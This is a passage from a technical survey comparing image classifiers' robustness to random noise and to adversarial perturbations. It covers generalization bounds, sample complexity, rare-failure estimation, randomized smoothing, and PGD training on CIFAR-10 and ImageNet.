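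They also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Their bound on the gap under noise grows with the logarithm of the network's width, while a related quantity for adversarial risk grows with the square root of the input dimension. Both results use Rademacher complexity.

### Fitting coin tosses

Take N training inputs, discard their labels, and toss a coin for each input to get a new label σₙ of +1 or −1. These labels contain nothing to learn. Now search a class F of functions, such as all networks with a given layout, for the one whose outputs agree best with the coins. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F is this best agreement, averaged over the coin tosses:

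Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/N) · Σ σₙ f(xₙ) ]

If every output is +1 or −1, a class with only one function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with random labels cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of labels has complexity 1.

A class that fits coin tosses well can also fit the accidents of a training sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every f in the class satisfies

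risk on new data ≤ risk on training data + 2 Rad(L) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where Rad(L) is the complexity of the losses that the functions in F produce. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, the last term is only 1.8 percentage points, so everything depends on Rad(L). Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, note that traditional bounds of this kind are often vacuous for deep networks, meaning that they allow any gap at all. More recent bounds do better by taking the size of the weights into account.

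Suppose a linear classifier's weights have Euclidean length at most W and its inputs have length at most R. Adding up N inputs with random signs is a random walk of N steps, which typically ends within about R√N of its start. The weights that best fit the signs point from the start of the walk to its end, so multiplying the distance by W and dividing by N gives a Rademacher complexity of at most WR/√N.

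### Theorem 2: noisy inputs as ordinary data

Wang and colleagues bound the gap by treating the SRR as the natural risk on noisy data. If each training image gets one noisy copy, the copies are N independent draws from the noisy distribution, so the standard theorem applies unchanged.

With C noisy copies of each image, the draws are no longer independent, because two noisy pictures of the same dog still show the same dog. The proof therefore treats the C copies of an image as one block and averages their losses. The blocks are independent. Their complexity can't exceed the average complexity of C separate noisy datasets, since letting each copy use a different function could only improve the fit to the coins. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

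SRR ≤ training loss on the noisy copies + 2γ · (mean of Rad(F) over the C noisy datasets) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where γ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the network's output. The N in the last term counts images, not copies, so drawing more noise doesn't make up for having few images. For Rad(F) itself, Wang and colleagues rely on an existing upper bound that grows as log d, where d is the number of units in the network's widest layer. Natural risk has a bound of the same form.

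The theorem applies only to a bounded loss that changes gradually. The error under noise uses the 0-1 loss, which jumps, and Wang and colleagues trained on cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so the theorem does not directly cover either. A common fix for the jump is to replace it with a steep ramp that never falls below the 0-1 loss.

### The adversary's extra term

This argument fails for an adversary, because the worst change to an image depends on the network. The standard theorem still holds, but to apply it we need the complexity of the adversarial losses, which we can calculate for linear classifiers.

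An adversary with a per-pixel limit of ε lowers every image's margin by ε‖w‖₁, the reach from the geometric argument. Because this deduction is the same for all N images, the coin tosses multiply it by the surplus of heads over tails, which is typically about √N. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, find that the adversary adds at most εM/(2√N) to the complexity, where M is the largest L1 norm in the class. If we limit only the Euclidean length of the weights to W, their L1 norm can be as large as W√d, so this bound can grow with the square root of the dimension d. If we limit the L1 norm directly, the bound does not depend on the dimension.

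Yin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for linear classifiers, so a tighter analysis could not remove the √d factor. The adversarial complexity is also never lower than the ordinary complexity. For neural networks, they also derive a lower bound that depends explicitly on the dimension. In their experiments, the adversarial gap grew with the input dimension, and penalising the L1 norm of the weights could reduce it.

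The d in log d is the width of the widest layer, while the d in √d is the input dimension, so comparing the two terms doesn't show that noise robustness carries over to new data and adversarial robustness doesn't. The constants in front of the terms are also unknown and could easily outweigh the difference between them. For an input dimension of 3,072, the natural logarithm is 8 and the square root is 55.

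A more basic problem is that Rademacher complexity describes the worst gap in a whole class of functions. High complexity means that some function in the class does much better on the training data than on new data, but training might never choose that function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound on complexity doesn't let them bound the adversarial gap, and say only that it suggests a larger gap.

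The √d also matters less than it seems to, because the length of an image grows as √d too. An image whose values are all 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has length 0.5√d, so the ordinary bound for linear classifiers is 0.5W√d/√N. At ε = 8/255, the adversary adds 0.016W√d/√N, an increase of 3%. Uniform noise with the same limit makes the image about 0.07% longer, so it raises the ordinary bound by about the same percentage. The log d bound for networks needs a similar qualification, since bounds of this type also depend on the length of the inputs, which increases with image size.

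Khim and Loh used much the same mathematics but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their upper bounds on adversarial risk shrink with N at the same rate as the ordinary ones, and they conclude that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization. For neural networks, their bound applies to a transformed loss that is at least as large as the adversarial loss, so the training error in the bound may be much higher than the actual adversarial training error. The result differs again when the flexibility of a class is measured by its VC dimension instead. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers.

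### How many examples robustness takes

We can also fix a problem and count the examples a learner needs, instead of comparing bounds. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) does this for two classes that are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The learner doesn't know θ, which has length √d and therefore coordinates of about 1 in size. Each coordinate of an example has a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single coordinate can be nearly useless for telling the classes apart.

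Even so, one labelled example is enough for a clean error below 1%. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y, which is +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal θ plus a lot of random noise, but the noise mostly cancels out over thousands of coordinates.

The random error in the weights doesn't cancel for an adversary, because how far an adversary can shift the classifier's score depends on the sizes of the weights and not their signs. With d = 3,072, σ = 4.5, and coordinates of θ equal to +1 or −1, the random error makes the L1 norm of the weights about 3.7 times that of θ. The adversary can then shift the score about 3.7 times as far, and the classifier gains nothing in return. By a bell-curve approximation, training on one example gives a clean error of about 0.5%, but an adversarial error of about 40% at ε = 0.25. Averaging four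 examples halves the random error and reduces the adversarial error to about 0.6%. With the true θ as weights, both errors would be practically zero.

Random noise of up to 0.25 per coordinate increases each coordinate's variance by only 0.1%, so the error under noise stays at about 0.5% after training on one example. In this problem, learning to withstand noise takes no more data than learning to classify clean inputs.

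In general, this averaging method needs a number of examples that grows as ε²√d to achieve adversarial robustness. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error of almost 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

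The result depends heavily on the data. In a second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for adversarial robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, like the thresholding used on MNIST, needs only one example for both. Schmidt and colleagues found that MNIST networks with an added thresholding layer needed far fewer training images to become robust.

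### Pockets of error and the choice of tolerance

Robey and colleagues claim that minimising the tolerance-level error, at a tolerance ρ above zero, can take far fewer examples than learning against an adversary. Their proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of outcomes. When the loss is either 0 or 1, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

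Their Proposition 4.2 constructs a class of classifiers for any tolerance ρ₀ below one half. The construction uses m inputs that are far apart, where m is log₂(1/ρ₀), rounded up, plus 1, and has one classifier for each string of m bits. Each classifier outputs 1 everywhere except in its own small regions, where it outputs 0, and it has a region near the i-th input only if its i-th bit is 1. An adversary can find a region of any size, so the adversarial errors on the m inputs can form all 2^m patterns, and the VC dimension is at least m. But a classifier's regions never fill more than a share ρ₀ of any input's perturbations, so they don't affect the result at tolerance ρ₀, and the VC dimension falls to 1.

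The saving is modest. Robey and colleagues call it exponential, but m is only 8 for a tolerance of 1% and 21 for a tolerance of one in a million. Learning is also easy at tolerance ρ₀ only because all the classifiers in this class have the same loss on every input, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, use similar pockets to prove that a tolerance can also fail to help. They study proper learning, where the learner must return a classifier from the given class, as ordinary network training does. For natural risk, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a proper learner with enough examples can get as close as we like to the best classifier in the class, whatever the data distribution. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that this guarantee fails for adversarial risk.

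Raman and colleagues show that a low VC dimension does not guarantee that proper learners succeed for the tolerance-level error either, at any fixed ρ. Using noise that is uniform over a ball, they give every classifier an extra pocket of errors near each input that fills exactly a share ρ of the perturbations. Each classifier is then exactly at the tolerance limit at every input, so one more tiny pocket makes it fail there. The class has a VC dimension of at most 1, but its tolerance-level errors can form every pattern on as many inputs as we like. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a class of this kind and a data distribution on which some classifier makes no tolerance-level errors, but the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning one that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

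The difficulty comes from the sudden jump at ρ. If we measure the learner at tolerance ρ but compare it with the best classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ*, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, and the learner only has to minimise the training error at ρ*. In the construction above, the large pockets already exceed ρ*, so every classifier fails the stricter test and the learner can easily match the best one.

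For the general proof, Raman and colleagues fit a ramp between the two jumps, rising from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ. The ramp has a limited slope, so small changes in an input's failure probability can't change the loss much. But the sample size the proof requires grows as 1/(ρ − ρ*)². With tolerances of 2% and 1%, that factor is 10,000. The required sample size is an upper bound, and real problems may need far fewer samples.

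Error under noise has no jump, because it is the average failure probability. Raman and colleagues prove that if a loss changes with the failure probability at a limited rate, minimising the average training loss learns every class with a finite VC dimension. Their result also covers the 0-1 loss, which the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not. It separates the two risks more clearly than the comparison of log d with √d. Minimising training error always works for error under noise if the VC dimension is finite, while for adversarial risk there are classes of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails. These classes are artificial, and the networks people train may not resemble them.

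They also prove that a learner minimising adversarial error on enough training examples will have a tolerance-level error on new data at most a small margin above the lowest adversarial risk in the class. This holds for any noise distribution inside the perturbation set, even one unknown during training. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ρ². So adversarial training can protect against noise on new data even when its protection against attacks doesn't carry over from the training data.

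### Gaps in trained networks

The PGD-trained network of Wang and colleagues behaved roughly that way. Ford and colleagues measured gaps under much heavier noise. They trained a separate network for each noise level σ and tested it at the same level.

| Network | Score | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 96.3% | 88.1% | 8.2 |
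| Same network | Uniform noise, 8/255 | 96.3% | 88.1% | 8.2 |
| Same network | PGD attack, 8/255 | 67.3% | 40.1% | 27.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, noise-trained, CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise, 8/255 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 5.7 |
| Ford and colleagues, noise-trained, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| Ford and colleagues, noise-trained, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
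| Ford and colleagues, noise-trained, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |
| Ford and colleagues, noise-trained, ImageNet | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 15.1 |
| Ford and colleagues, noise-trained, ImageNet | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% | 11.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the 27-point gap as a limitation of adversarial risk whatever the training method. Their other three networks had adversarial gaps of 0.1 points or less because they failed under almost every attack on both training and test images, so the small gaps are little advantage. For networks that do learn to resist attacks, the gap can be larger than 27 points. Schmidt and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both report a CIFAR-10 network whose adversarial accuracy was about 47% on test images and roughly 50 points higher on training images.

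From training to test images, the PGD-trained network's accuracy drops 8 points on clean images and 27 points under attack. Much of the difference between these drops may arise because being correct under attack requires a larger margin. An image counts as correct when its margin is above zero, and as correct under attack when its margin exceeds the adversary's reach. We also assume, only for convenience, that margins follow a bell curve with the same spread for training and test images. The network's test accuracies of 88.1% clean and 40.1% under attack then imply an average test margin 1.18 standard deviations above zero and a reach of 1.43. Its clean training accuracy of 96.3% implies an average training margin of 1.79. The predicted training accuracy under attack is therefore Φ(1.79 − 1.43), or 64%, close to the measured 67.3%.

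On this model, training raises the margins of the training images by 0.61 standard deviations relative to those of new images. This shift changes the clean score by 8 points and the adversarial score by 24, because few images have margins near zero and many have margins near the reach. Most of the adversarial gap therefore doesn't require a separate kind of overfitting.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a second check. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained ResNet-18 had a gap of 25.0 points under attack and 11.4 points under noise of about 8/255. Given the noise gap, the bell-curve model predicts an adversarial gap of 24.7 points. The noise gap must include images that the network gets wrong when clean, because its test score under noise is 99.6% on the images it gets right when clean.

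The corruption-trained network had a noise gap of 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training. The gaps also depended on the adversarial training method. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had gaps of 8.4 points under attack and 5.3 under noise. Its adversarial gap was smaller than the PGD-trained network's noise gap, but its clean accuracy was also about ten points lower.

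Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network would change if one training example were different. If the loss is smooth in the weights, two training runs that differ in one example stay close, and the bound on the generalization gap shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. Corruption training keeps this property because an average of smooth losses is smooth. The maximum used in worst-case training need not be smooth, because a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one and abruptly change the gradient. This adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with n. Penalties that keep the outputs on clean and attacked inputs similar can reduce this term, which is consistent with the smaller gaps of logit pairing and similar methods.

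This argument again compares upper bounds, and the bound for adversarial training is loose, since part of its extra term remains even when the perturbation radius is zero and adversarial training is identical to ordinary training. The argument offers a plausible mechanism, but it can't establish that one gap must be larger than the other.

The results of Ford and colleagues are the best evidence against treating small gaps as a general property of random noise. As σ rose from 0.00625 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 4 points to 37, which is larger than the adversarial gap that Wang and colleagues measured. The complexity bound hardly changes over this range because the noise increases the images' norm only slightly, so the bound doesn't explain the increase in the gap.

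Memorisation is a likely cause. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.3 in every pixel value are a Euclidean distance of 16.6 apart. Noise with σ = 0.25 would have to move one image 8.3 towards the other, or 33 standard deviations, before the noisy copy was closer to the wrong image. A network can therefore memorise a training image's label and still output it under heavy noise, even when the noise is different each time. For a new image, it has to rely on features of the object that the noise has obscured.

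ImageNet has over a million training images, which are much harder to memorise. On this dataset, the gap fell from 15.1 points at σ = 0.1 to 11.2 at σ = 0.8, and it was never larger than the 15.6-point clean gap of a network trained without noise. The architecture was also different, so the amount of data may not fully explain the result.

### Adversarial accuracy since 2018

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues also suggests using more data to improve adversarial robustness. The 47% adversarial accuracy they reported on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was the best published result in 2018. Small networks have barely improved on it. The best ResNet-18 in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues reached 49% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

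Larger networks trained with extra images have done much better. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) used synthetic images from generative models and reached about 74% accuracy against AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, Liu, Dong and colleagues (*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, 2023) reached just under 60%.

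Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from their results to predict that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90%, however much data and computing power went into training. They estimated a similar ceiling for people, because some attacks within the 8/255 limit change a small, blurry image so much that it no longer matches its label.

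## How each risk is measured, and what a measurement can show

An adversarial accuracy, such as the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, is the share of images on which a particular set of attacks failed. A better attack might succeed on some of them. Error under noise is easier to measure because it is an average over random draws. Anyone who can run the network can estimate it and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

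### One noisy copy per image

The simplest method is to add one random corruption to each test image and count the wrong answers. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which approximates an average by random sampling. If the true error under noise is p and the N test images are independent, the share of wrong answers has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / N )

For 10,000 images and an error of 10%, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 9.4% to 10.6%.

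A single draw says very little about any one image, so it may seem better to make many noisy copies of each. With C copies per image, the variance of the estimate is

( Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)] / C ) / N

where q is an image's failure probability. Var(q) comes from differences between images, and extra copies don't reduce it. They reduce only the other term, which comes from the luck of the noise. Suppose 6% of images always fail, 8% fail half the time and the rest never fail. The error under noise is 10%, Var(q) is 0.07 and E[q(1 − q)] is 0.02. One copy per image gives a standard error of 0.30 points, and infinitely many copies would give 0.26.

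Wang and colleagues found that one copy was usually accurate enough for testing. It also worked for training, where one corruption per image performed about as well as five and took no longer than ordinary training. The precision is ample for comparing their CIFAR-10 networks. The errors under noise of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were 7.6% and 11.9%, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.4 points. (This covers the choice of test images and noise, but not the variation between training runs, which they reduced by averaging over five.)

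Using one corrupted copy per image works less well on a small dataset. With 100 images and a 10% error rate, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and extra copies barely help if the aim is to predict performance on new images. If only those 100 images matter, the Var(q) term disappears and extra copies help a lot. For this case, Wang and colleagues tried an adaptive method that draws more copies of images whose results vary. It was somewhat more precise than plain sampling for the same number of network runs, but had no noticeable advantage on larger datasets.

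### When failures are rare

Plain sampling works poorly for a single input that almost never fails. If the failure probability is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, so n draws without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that q is below about 3/n. After ten thousand such draws, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a failure.

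These rare failures hardly affect the average over a test set, whether an image fails once in a million draws or once in a trillion. They matter when somebody has to certify one particular situation, such as two aircraft on a collision course.

Webb and colleagues estimated such probabilities with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It uses their property function s, which is negative while the network's answer on the image stays the same and reaches zero when the answer changes. With their main settings, the method works as follows:

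1. Draw 10,000 random corruptions of the image and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level at the value of s that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the other 90%, and duplicate survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Give each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any move that would take it below the level or outside the range of the noise. The duplicates drift apart and become a fresh sample of corruptions above the level.
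5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until at least 10% of the copies are failures.
6. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If twelve rounds each keep 10% of the copies, and 40% of the copies in the thirteenth are failures, the estimate is 0.1¹² × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻¹³. This takes about 120 million runs of the network. If the random moves mix the copies thoroughly, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 250 trillion runs for the same precision.

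When the image has no failures, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. A positive estimate comes with actual failures, which prove that the network can fail, but a reported zero is only statistical evidence that there are no failures, because they may occupy a region too small for the method to reach.

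Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with typically three seconds for splitting. Splitting also estimated the probability of each violation, which verification does not do. On larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

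Another experiment compared splitting with a certification method by Wong and Kolter on 50 MNIST digits. Certification proves that some images have no failures within the limit but can miss others that also have none, so its count of robust images is a lower bound. Splitting gives an upper bound, because it assigns zero to every image with no failures and may also assign zero to images whose failures are extremely rare. Certification ran out of memory for changes of up to 0.2 or 0.3 per pixel, while splitting could still measure them. The network was being trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, and after about 20 passes through the training data, its failures under noise of up to 0.3 began to grow more common again.

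### Using gradients to find rare failures

The random moves in splitting become inefficient in high dimensions because almost all of a random step runs parallel to the boundary between two answers. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) used the network's gradient to steer the moves.

A sharp cut-off level provides no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with smooth weights. Let V be the amount by which s falls short of zero, with V = 0 for a failure. The method samples corruptions in proportion to their probability under the noise multiplied by e^(−βV). At β = 0 this is the original noise. As β increases, corruptions far from failure become rare, and in the limit only failures remain. At each stage, the method uses the average change in weight where splitting uses the surviving fraction. An accept-or-reject rule corrects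 for the gradient steering, which would otherwise produce too many failures.

They compared the two methods on an MNIST digit with noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, where the failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient method needed about ten moves per round for its average estimate to be correct, and splitting needed at least 500. With fewer moves, splitting's estimates were much too low. On an ImageNet photograph, splitting gave an estimate of zero for a ResNet-18 even with large numbers of copies and moves, although the gradient methods gave about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If that is right, ten billion plain random draws would have included about 110 failures.

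Underestimates are the dangerous mistakes here because they make a network look safer than it is. The reference value for the MNIST digit came from a long run of the gradient method, so it isn't an independent check, although splitting converged to the same value. Tit and colleagues also used a linear classifier whose failure probability they could calculate exactly. At a probability of 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate for the same amount of computation. At 10⁻⁶, the advantage disappeared once every method had enough runs.

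The mathematical guarantees for both methods hold only as the number of copies goes to infinity. An earlier paper by the same team, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), tests only whether the failure probability is below a chosen critical level, but its guarantees for that test hold with a finite number of samples.

Adversarial attacks can also speed up the search. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use an attack to locate failures and then concentrate the random draws there. To correct for this concentration, they weight each draw by its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the new sampling scheme. If the boundary is flat and seven standard deviations from the input, the network fails on about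 one in a trillion draws of plain Gaussian noise, but on half the draws when the noise is centred on the boundary. The method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It needs an effective attack and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

### Guarantees for a whole distribution

Measuring the tolerance-level error requires judging each image separately, and many of these judgements can be wrong if they are based on a modest number of draws. Mu and Lim criticise Robey and colleagues for using the raw failure rate in 100 draws. At a tolerance of 1%, an image passes if at most one of its 100 draws fails. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

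Mu and Lim instead use an exact binomial test, which passes an image only if so few failures would be unlikely at a failure rate equal to the tolerance. They then convert the results into bounds on accuracy under noise for the whole data distribution. Let S be the share of inputs that pass, κ the tolerance and α the error rate allowed in each test. Accuracy under noise is then at least

(1 − κ)(S − α) / (1 + α)

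and at most

1 − κ + κS / (1 − α)

At α = 0, these bounds are the ones that link the tolerance-level error to the error under noise. On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was just over 90.6%, for a network trained with Robey and colleagues' method, and the second highest was slightly above 80%, for a PGD-trained network.

These bounds are an indirect way to measure average accuracy under noise. With κ = α = 1% and S = 90%, that accuracy could be anywhere from 87.2% to 99.9%, and even an image that never fails needs 459 draws to pass. S is also a share of the whole population, which we can only estimate from the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, one draw for each of 10,000 independent images is enough to estimate accuracy under noise to within 1.4 points, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the network. The per-image tests are more useful for measuring the tolerance-level error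 itself, or in combination with formal verification, where only the images that a verifier has not proved safe need sampling.

Measuring error at a single noise level also doesn't show how quickly the error grows as noise increases. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot this as a "robustness curve". At each level of Gaussian noise, they repeatedly corrupt a dataset and find the value that the network's squared error stays below in 95% of the repeats. They then divide this value by the squared error on clean data. For classifiers, the squared error compares the predicted probabilities with the true label. The method requires only the network's outputs. On five small datasets, an S-shaped curve fitted the results closely.

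Dividing by the clean error makes accurate networks look fragile. The error of Levene and Harris's MNIST network doubles at a noise level of 0.15, while their heart disease classifier's error hasn't quite doubled at 1.0. But the MNIST network's clean error is 0.014 and the heart disease classifier's is 0.106, so the doubled MNIST error is about a quarter of the other network's clean error. Levene and Harris also rank the five networks by an index that uses only the shape of each curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This index is a poor guide to how much noise a network can take, because the network it ranks first, which predicts cancer death rates, has the error that doubles soonest, at a noise level of 0.055. The 95% figure also applies only to new noise on the same data, not to new inputs.

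### Attacks and verifiers bound adversarial risk

Adversarial risk depends on the single worst change to each image, and sampling gives no unbiased estimate of a maximum. Ford and colleagues note that calculating this risk exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, so no efficient algorithm can calculate it in general unless P = NP. In practice, researchers find lower and upper bounds on it.

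An attack searches for a harmful change to an image. Finding one proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but a harmful change may exist even if the attack finds none, so the share of images misclassified under attack is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. A verifier tries to prove that no harmful change exists, and the share of images it can't certify is an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 30, the adversarial risk on those images is between 45% and 70%. Mu and Lim observe that the gap between the two bounds is often substantial.

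Testing more images reduces the sampling error of an attack score, but it doesn't reveal the harmful changes that the attack missed. Wang and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to measure an adversarial error of 59.9% for their PGD-trained network. A stronger attack could only have raised this figure. Mu and Lim point out that attack scores can also rank networks wrongly, because training against one attack may protect a network better against that attack than against others.

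### Noise as a check on defences

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Larger changes that push pixels over the rounding thresholds can still alter the network's output. The defended network scores better against PGD even if the changes needed to cause an error are as small as before.

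Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several published defences had this problem. The ImageNet defences that brought no improvement under Gaussian noise in Ford and colleagues' test had the same problem. They included using fewer brightness levels, JPEG compression, denoising, and random resizing and padding. There was plenty of room for improvement, since training an ImageNet network with noise raised its average accuracy over five strengths of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%.

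The noise test needs only the network's predictions, so hiding the gradient does not affect it. It also takes much less work than designing a new attack for each defence. A defence that moves errors farther from an image should also make them rarer under noise, so a claim that it does move them farther is suspect if it has not been shown to reduce errors under noise.

The check can be wrong in both directions. It would have rejected the adversarially trained MNIST network that rounds pixels to black or white, and it would have passed Wang and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified almost every image under PGD attack. Failing the check is a good reason to try a stronger attack, but passing it is only weak evidence that a network is secure.

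Hidden gradients would also be a problem for the gradient-informed estimators of rare failures, which use gradients to guide their moves. Splitting uses only the network's scores, so it avoids this weakness.

### Randomized smoothing turns noise into a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a classifier with a proven limit on what an adversary can do. To classify an image x, the method makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary network on them, and returns the most common answer.

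Changing the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote is then guaranteed to stay the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

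R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve probability Φ. If all the other votes go to one label, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

This is the same as the distance formula for a linear classifier with an error rate of 1 − p_A, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The noisy copies that get the winning label fill a region with probability p_A. A region on one side of a flat boundary loses probability at least as fast as any other region with probability p_A when the cloud shifts. Even then, the winning label keeps its majority until the image has moved σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the guarantee holds for every network. But it applies only to the majority vote, and the underlying network may still have errors much closer to the image.

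In practice, p_A is estimated by sampling, so the rule for rare failures limits the radius that can be certified. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least 99.7%, which certifies a radius of 0.69 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.00, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by less than 50%.

The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel is demanding by this measure. An adversary who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount moves it a distance of 1.74. Certifying this radius at σ = 0.25 would require the network to misclassify fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, and confirming that would take well over a trillion draws. With σ = 1, p_A would need to be only 96%, but few networks could recognise a small photograph under that much noise. Wang and colleagues note that more noise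 can increase the certified radius but reduces accuracy, and that in the limit of infinite noise the smoothed classifier gives every image the same label.

They also applied smoothing to their own networks. It made the networks more robust to adversaries, as intended, but did not improve accuracy under noise and usually made it slightly worse. Their explanation is that smoothing encourages a network to give the same answer at neighbouring points, whether or not that answer is right. They give no figures for either effect.

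For example, if a network choosing between two labels is wrong on 30% of the noisy copies of an image, a large vote is almost always right, and smoothing removes nearly all the errors. If the network is wrong on 60% of the copies, the vote is almost always wrong, so smoothing increases the error on that image from 60% to nearly 100%. Smoothing changes very little when the network is already right or wrong on nearly every copy. When a smoothed network is tested under noise, its input is already noisy, and the vote adds more noise. If both kinds of noise are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the underlying network has to classify images whose noise has √2 times that standard deviation.

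## Training experiments on small image datasets

Randomized smoothing adds noise when a trained network classifies a new image. Adding noise during training changes the network, and in most experiments has improved its accuracy under noise.

### Corruption training and PGD training

Ordinary training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, it calculates the cross-entropy loss, finds how the loss depends on each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Corruption training first draws a noisy copy of each image and calculates the loss on the copies instead of the originals. The noise is new on every pass through the data, so on average the updates point in the direction that lowers the SRR on the training set.

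PGD training uses an attacked copy of each image instead of a random one:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the perturbation limit.
2. Find how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than the limit, usually 8/255, from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues used seven rounds, and Robey and colleagues used ten with a step of 2/255.
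5. Update the weights using the loss on the attacked copy.

Each round of the attack takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with seven rounds should therefore take roughly eight times as long, but Wang and colleagues found it about six times slower. In Zhang and colleagues' PRBench experiments, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds with ordinary or corruption training and 30 seconds with ten-round PGD training.

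### Four networks under noise and attack

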